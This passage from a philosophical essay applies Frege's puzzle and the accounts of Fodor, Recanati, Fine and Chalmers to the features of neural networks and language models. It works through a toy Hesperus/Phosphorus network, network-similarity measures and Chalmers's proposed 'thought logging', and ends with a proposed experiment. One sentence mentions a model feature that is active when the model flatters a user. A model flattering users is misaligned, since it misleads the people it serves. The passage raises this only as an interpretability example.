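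They illustrate this with a jury deciding whether Dr Gustav Lauben is guilty. Franz thinks of Lauben as a man born in Dresden, and Otto thinks of him as a man who lives at a certain address in Jena. If evidence emerges that the culprit was from Dresden, Franz will see why it matters but Otto won't, so they are not really considering the same question. But if Lauben has been wounded, two people who think of him in different ways can still send the medics to the right man.

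By this standard, two AI agents need only a shared referent when one gives the other a patient's name to book an appointment, but they need a shared sense to work out a diagnosis together. Researchers could test for a shared sense by giving two models the same evidence and checking whether it changes their answers in the same way. Two models could pass this test even if their feature directions were completely different.

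Schüle expects models trained on large, similar datasets to form similar representations, and in that respect he considers the representations objective. If so, they are more like the image in Frege's telescope than the one on a single observer's retina. But he bases this on broad similarities in models' performance, and a Frege case can depend on a much smaller difference, such as whether a particular model has learned that Jack Back is David Guetta.

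### Symbols

Jerry Fodor agreed that something must distinguish two concepts with the same referent, but denied that they had to differ in content. As Stainton and Viger (2000) explain in *Review of Concepts*, Fodor used "mode of presentation" for whatever distinguishes them. Frege thought this was a sense, whereas Fodor thought it was a symbol in the head, part of a mental language often called Mentalese. On this view, Xavier has two symbols for Dylan, while Wyatt uses only one, but all the symbols have the same content.

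The toy network, for example, calculates its answers from activations and weights, and each weight belongs to H or to P, not to Venus. We can predict every answer from these activations and weights without mentioning senses. Step 3 is then false, because a difference between vehicles is enough to explain a difference in behaviour. Rupert also defends a solution he calls "quasi-syntactic" in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, where syntax concerns a symbol's form, not its meaning.

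Fodor's account needs a way to decide which differences between vehicles matter. The second version of the toy network still had two vehicles but no Frege case, because only the sum of H and P affected its answers. A difference matters only if it affects later computation. According to Gray, Fodor characterised mental names by their causal or functional roles, which would solve this problem. But then we need to know a feature's role to count symbols, even if the role isn't part of the content.

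Kripke's Peter is another difficulty, because he has one name, "Paderewski", for what he takes to be two men. Michaelson and Textor report Fodor's view that speech can be ambiguous but thought can't, so Peter must have two mental symbols. They believe instead that a person could think in an ambiguous language if context settled the sense each time. A language model's activations at "Paderewski" will differ between a concert review and a political history simply because the surrounding text differs. To support Fodor, researchers would have to show that the model uses some of this difference to keep two sets of facts separate. *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) argues that most of what Fodor wrote about Frege's problem in a later book, *LOT 2*, is mistaken.

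Explaining actions raises another problem. We explain what people do by relying on the rule that if someone wants a result and believes they can get it only by taking some step, then, other things being equal, they will try to take that step. Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that this works only if the result they want and the result in the belief have the same content. They doubt that even logical equivalence would be enough.

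Suppose an AI agent's goal is to book David Guetta, and it has learned that the only way to book Jack Back is to write to a certain address. If content is just reference, the goal and the belief match, and the rule predicts that the agent will write to that address, but in a Frege case it won't. Fodor could count this as one of the exceptions covered by "other things being equal". That is reasonable if exceptions are rare, but language models often answer correctly about something under one name and incorrectly under another, even if many of these failures aren't Frege cases.

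Alternatively, the rule could require the goal and the belief to use the same symbol. This handles the booking agent, but to apply the rule to other agents, we would need to recognise when two symbols are the same in each one, whatever directions it uses. *Reference and Naturalism* raises a more general doubt about whether a theory of meaning based only on what symbols denote can deal with Frege's and Kripke's puzzles.

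### Files and relations

Other philosophers explain the difference between Xavier and Wyatt by how their beliefs are organised. Gray describes a group of theories, including François Recanati's, on which the mind keeps beliefs in files. A thinker can reason as though two beliefs in the same file are about the same thing, without a further belief that they are. Wyatt's beliefs are in one file and Xavier's are in two. Recanati regards files as a kind of sense that doesn't depend on descriptions, whereas Millikan concludes that there are no modes of presentation in thought. In the toy network, H and its outgoing weights would make up one file, and P and its outgoing weights another.

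Files can explain a case that is awkward for simpler theories. In another of Gray's examples, Brown believes that Dylan is Zimmerman but doesn't know that he is from Minnesota. Compare what happens if Brown accepts one of these:

- "Dylan is a Minnesotan. But Dylan is not Zimmerman."
- "Zimmerman is a Minnesotan. But Dylan is not Zimmerman."

Brown will then respond differently if asked whether Zimmerman is a Minnesotan. The second sentence is the same in both versions, so the first must have affected Brown differently, even though Brown still thought at that point that Dylan was Zimmerman. This makes sense if learning an identity can link two files without merging them, so that the new fact went into whichever file matched the name.

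But a model's knowledge often seems less organised than a file. If Wyatt has a Dylan file, he should be able to use its contents whether he starts from the name or from one of the facts. Models with the reversal curse can often do only one of these. The evidence on aliases is also a problem for the file theory, because models seem to partly share knowledge between an entity's names, whereas two beliefs are either in the same file or in different ones. A file theorist could allow information to leak between files, but would then have to say how much leakage makes two files into one.

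Relationists, such as Kit Fine, think that nothing in the content of either belief individually distinguishes Xavier from Wyatt. As Gray explains their view, the content of a person's beliefs also includes a coordination relation, which holds between parts of those beliefs that represent the same thing as the same. Wyatt's two beliefs about Dylan stand in this relation, but Xavier's do not. If features work the same way, H and P individually have the same content, so step 4 is false. Something like step 5 is still true, because the content of the whole network is more than a list of referents.

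This fits the toy network result, in which a link between H and P ended the Frege case. The link left the outgoing weights unchanged, and each name still activated its own feature. A relationist can say that the link coordinated two features whose individual contents stayed the same. A Fregean has to say either that the link changed a sense or that the network learned an identity while both senses stayed the same.

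Gray notes that, under relationism, a name's contribution can depend on words far away from it, which makes it harder to explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. Networks raise another problem. Coordination should presumably run in both directions, but a one-way link lets the network retrieve all its stored information under "Hesperus" and not under "Phosphorus". A relationist would have to either allow one-way coordination or deny that such a link is coordination.

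### Connections

Inferential-role theorists identify a feature's sense with what leads to it and what it leads to. This gives Fregeans an account of what a sense is. It also makes networks A and B alike, because each name has the same effects in both.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts theories of this kind, which emphasise how a system uses a state, with theories based on the information a state carries. Information-based theories work well for perception, and use-based theories work better for abstract concepts such as democracy, so philosophers increasingly combine the two, as Chalmers notes. In a combined theory, a feature's history or the information it carries could fix its referent, and its connections could fix its sense. Two features with different connections could then have the same referent, as a Frege case requires.

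The disadvantage is that step 3 becomes true almost by definition. If a feature's content includes all its effects, then any difference in effects is a difference in content, and we learn nothing new about H and P from the argument. Content also becomes very unstable. If a model learns one more fact about Venus in training, some of H's connections change and so does its sense. We then can't easily say that the model learned this fact under the same mode of presentation as before.

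In Fodor and Lepore's example, you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. They ask how many differences like this we can have and still share a concept of Nebraska. One reply is that only some connections contribute to a concept's sense. For example, "visible at dusk" might be part of the sense of "Hesperus" while "has no moons" isn't. Fodor and Lepore doubt there is a principled way to draw this line. Another reply is to require only similar senses, not identical ones, but this requires a way to measure similarity between minds.

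### Comparing content across networks

A network's activations place each thing it represents at a point in a space. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the closer two points are, the more similar their content. Fodor and Lepore replied that this works only within one space. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and we have no obvious way to match their dimensions.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compare networks by the distances between activations, so they don't have to match dimensions. They run two networks on the same *m* inputs and, in each network, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances per network. They measure similarity as the correlation between the two lists of distances.

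For example, suppose a network with one hidden neuron has activations of 0, 1 and 4 for three colours. The distances between them are 1, 3 and 4. A network with two hidden neurons represents the same colours as (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (4.8, 6.4), with distances of 2, 6 and 8. These are twice the first network's distances, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though neither neuron in the second network has to correspond to the neuron in the first.

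Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways. Three used measurements of light at different wavelengths, written as decimals, binary numbers or activity spread over several units. The fourth numbered the samples in order, which still carried some information because the samples were grouped by colour.

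| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Different encodings of the light measurements | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, between 3 and 10 hidden neurons | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal measurements and numbered samples, with less training | About 0.3 |

These networks formed similar representations despite different starting weights and sizes. The result for different encodings is less impressive, because the encodings were already similar. The decimal version and the one spread over several units had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. The 0.3 figure is more relevant to Frege cases, since it comes from comparing networks that learned the same categories from very different inputs. Laakso and Cottrell think the shorter training probably explains why it is so low.

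Churchland welcomed this work as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who disagreed. They accused Churchland of confusing neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hard or soft. Showing that two brains are in similar states does not show that the states have similar content.

The toy network illustrates their point if we exchange network A's weights for dusk and dawn, so that it outputs dawn for Hesperus and dusk for Phosphorus. The distances between its activations don't change, because they don't depend on the outgoing weights. Laakso and Cottrell's measure would therefore rate the original and altered networks as a perfect match, even though they give different answers for both names. This problem didn't arise in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments because they compared only networks that had learned the same colour categories.

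Even a good measure of similarity might not be enough. Fodor and Lepore note that being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. Michaelson and Textor make a related point, that Frege cared about identical senses because the inference "P, therefore P" is justified only if P has the same sense both times. A correlation of 0.93 between two models' distances leaves open whether one model's conclusion about Venus answers the question posed to the other.

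### Reading beliefs from a network

Chalmers sees these questions as partly practical. He wants researchers to identify a network's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, as well as its concepts. His long-term goal is "thought logging", an automatic record of the most important of these attitudes over time. The log for a chess program might record that its goal is to win and that it is 80% confident a certain queen move will win. Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough to avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds.

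A log of the toy network that recorded only referents would contain both "Venus is visible at dawn" and "Venus is not visible at dawn", and a reader could not tell from it which answer the network would give to the next question. This is probably the best practical argument for recording something finer-grained than reference.

But Chalmers also suggests mechanism logging, in which the log would record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude instead of a sense. The entries could then be "Venus is visible at dawn, through P" and "Venus is not visible at dawn, through H". They combine a referent with a vehicle, in line with Fodor's theory, and they are enough to predict the network's answers. However, they provide no way to compare H with a feature in another network.

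Another option is Chalmers's narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. The narrow content of a thought about water might be something like "the clear liquid around here". For H, one could try "the planet that is visible at dusk but not at dawn", which matches all three of the toy network's answers about Hesperus. But Venus doesn't fit this description, because it is also visible at dawn. If the description fixed H's referent, H would not stand for Venus. Narrow content can therefore explain the network's answers here, but it can't also determine the referent, as Frege wanted a sense to do.

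Anyone building a thought log also has to distinguish Frege cases from unreliable processing. Chalmers reports that when researchers use causal tracing to locate and edit facts in a model, "Cheese" and "Fromage" behave quite separately. He takes this as a sign that causal tracing isn't finding a robust representation of the concept. A Fregean might instead attribute the result to two senses, and Fodor to two symbols. To choose between these interpretations, we would need to know whether the model handles each word consistently and whether it treats the two words as names for the same thing.

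Sceptics doubt that such questions have answers. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan asks whether and how assigning content to a system's states helps explain its mental abilities. We could interpret H as standing for Venus under an evening sense, for Venus with no sense, or just for the word "Hesperus". The network's weights, activations and answers are the same on every interpretation. Chalmers himself warns that some features may not correspond to concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters a user might reflect a tendency to flatter without representing flattery.

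This scepticism is more persuasive about senses than about referents. When the network denies that Hesperus is visible at dawn, we need a referent to say that it is wrong, since the mistake is about Venus. We don't need a sense to call the answer wrong or to calculate it. The case for senses is strongest if there are patterns across many models that we can describe only by grouping features by how they present a thing.

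### What each account predicts

These philosophers developed their theories mainly for human thought and language, so applying them to features takes some extrapolation.

| What distinguishes the features | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Senses | Different inputs that present a thing in the same way have similar effects, even across models with different features |
| Symbols | A model that treats one thing as two has two internal states for it, even if both names have the same spelling |
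| Files | A model can combine any two facts that it learned under the same name |
| Relations | Changing only the link between two features can start or end a Frege case |
| Connections | Two features gradually come to have the same sense as training gives them the same uses |
| Nothing in their content | Knowing the senses never improves predictions once we know the referents, activations and weights |

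The prediction about symbols is hard to refute because a model's activations nearly always differ between two contexts. The reversal curse is already evidence against the prediction about files. The toy network behaves as relationists would expect. Adding a subject's English name to a question helped real models only somewhat, but the models may have had other problems with the questions.

The prediction about senses would be the most informative to test. Researchers could invent a planet and train several models, from different random seeds, on two sets of texts about it that never say they describe the same planet. One set would use the name "Orvane" and the description "the red light over the harbour", and the other would use "Telsi" and "the pale light over the hills". Pictures could accompany both sets. The researchers would then give each model a new fact about "the red light over the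 harbour" and ask about the planet in each of the other ways it was presented.

If senses matter, the fact should transfer to "Orvane" and the harbour pictures more easily than to "Telsi" and the hill pictures, and the same grouping should appear in every model. But texts that present the planet in the same way will also tend to use the same words. To control for this, the researchers could use the harbour vocabulary equally often in texts about a different planet. If facts transferred to that planet just as easily, shared vocabulary would explain the grouping without any need for senses.
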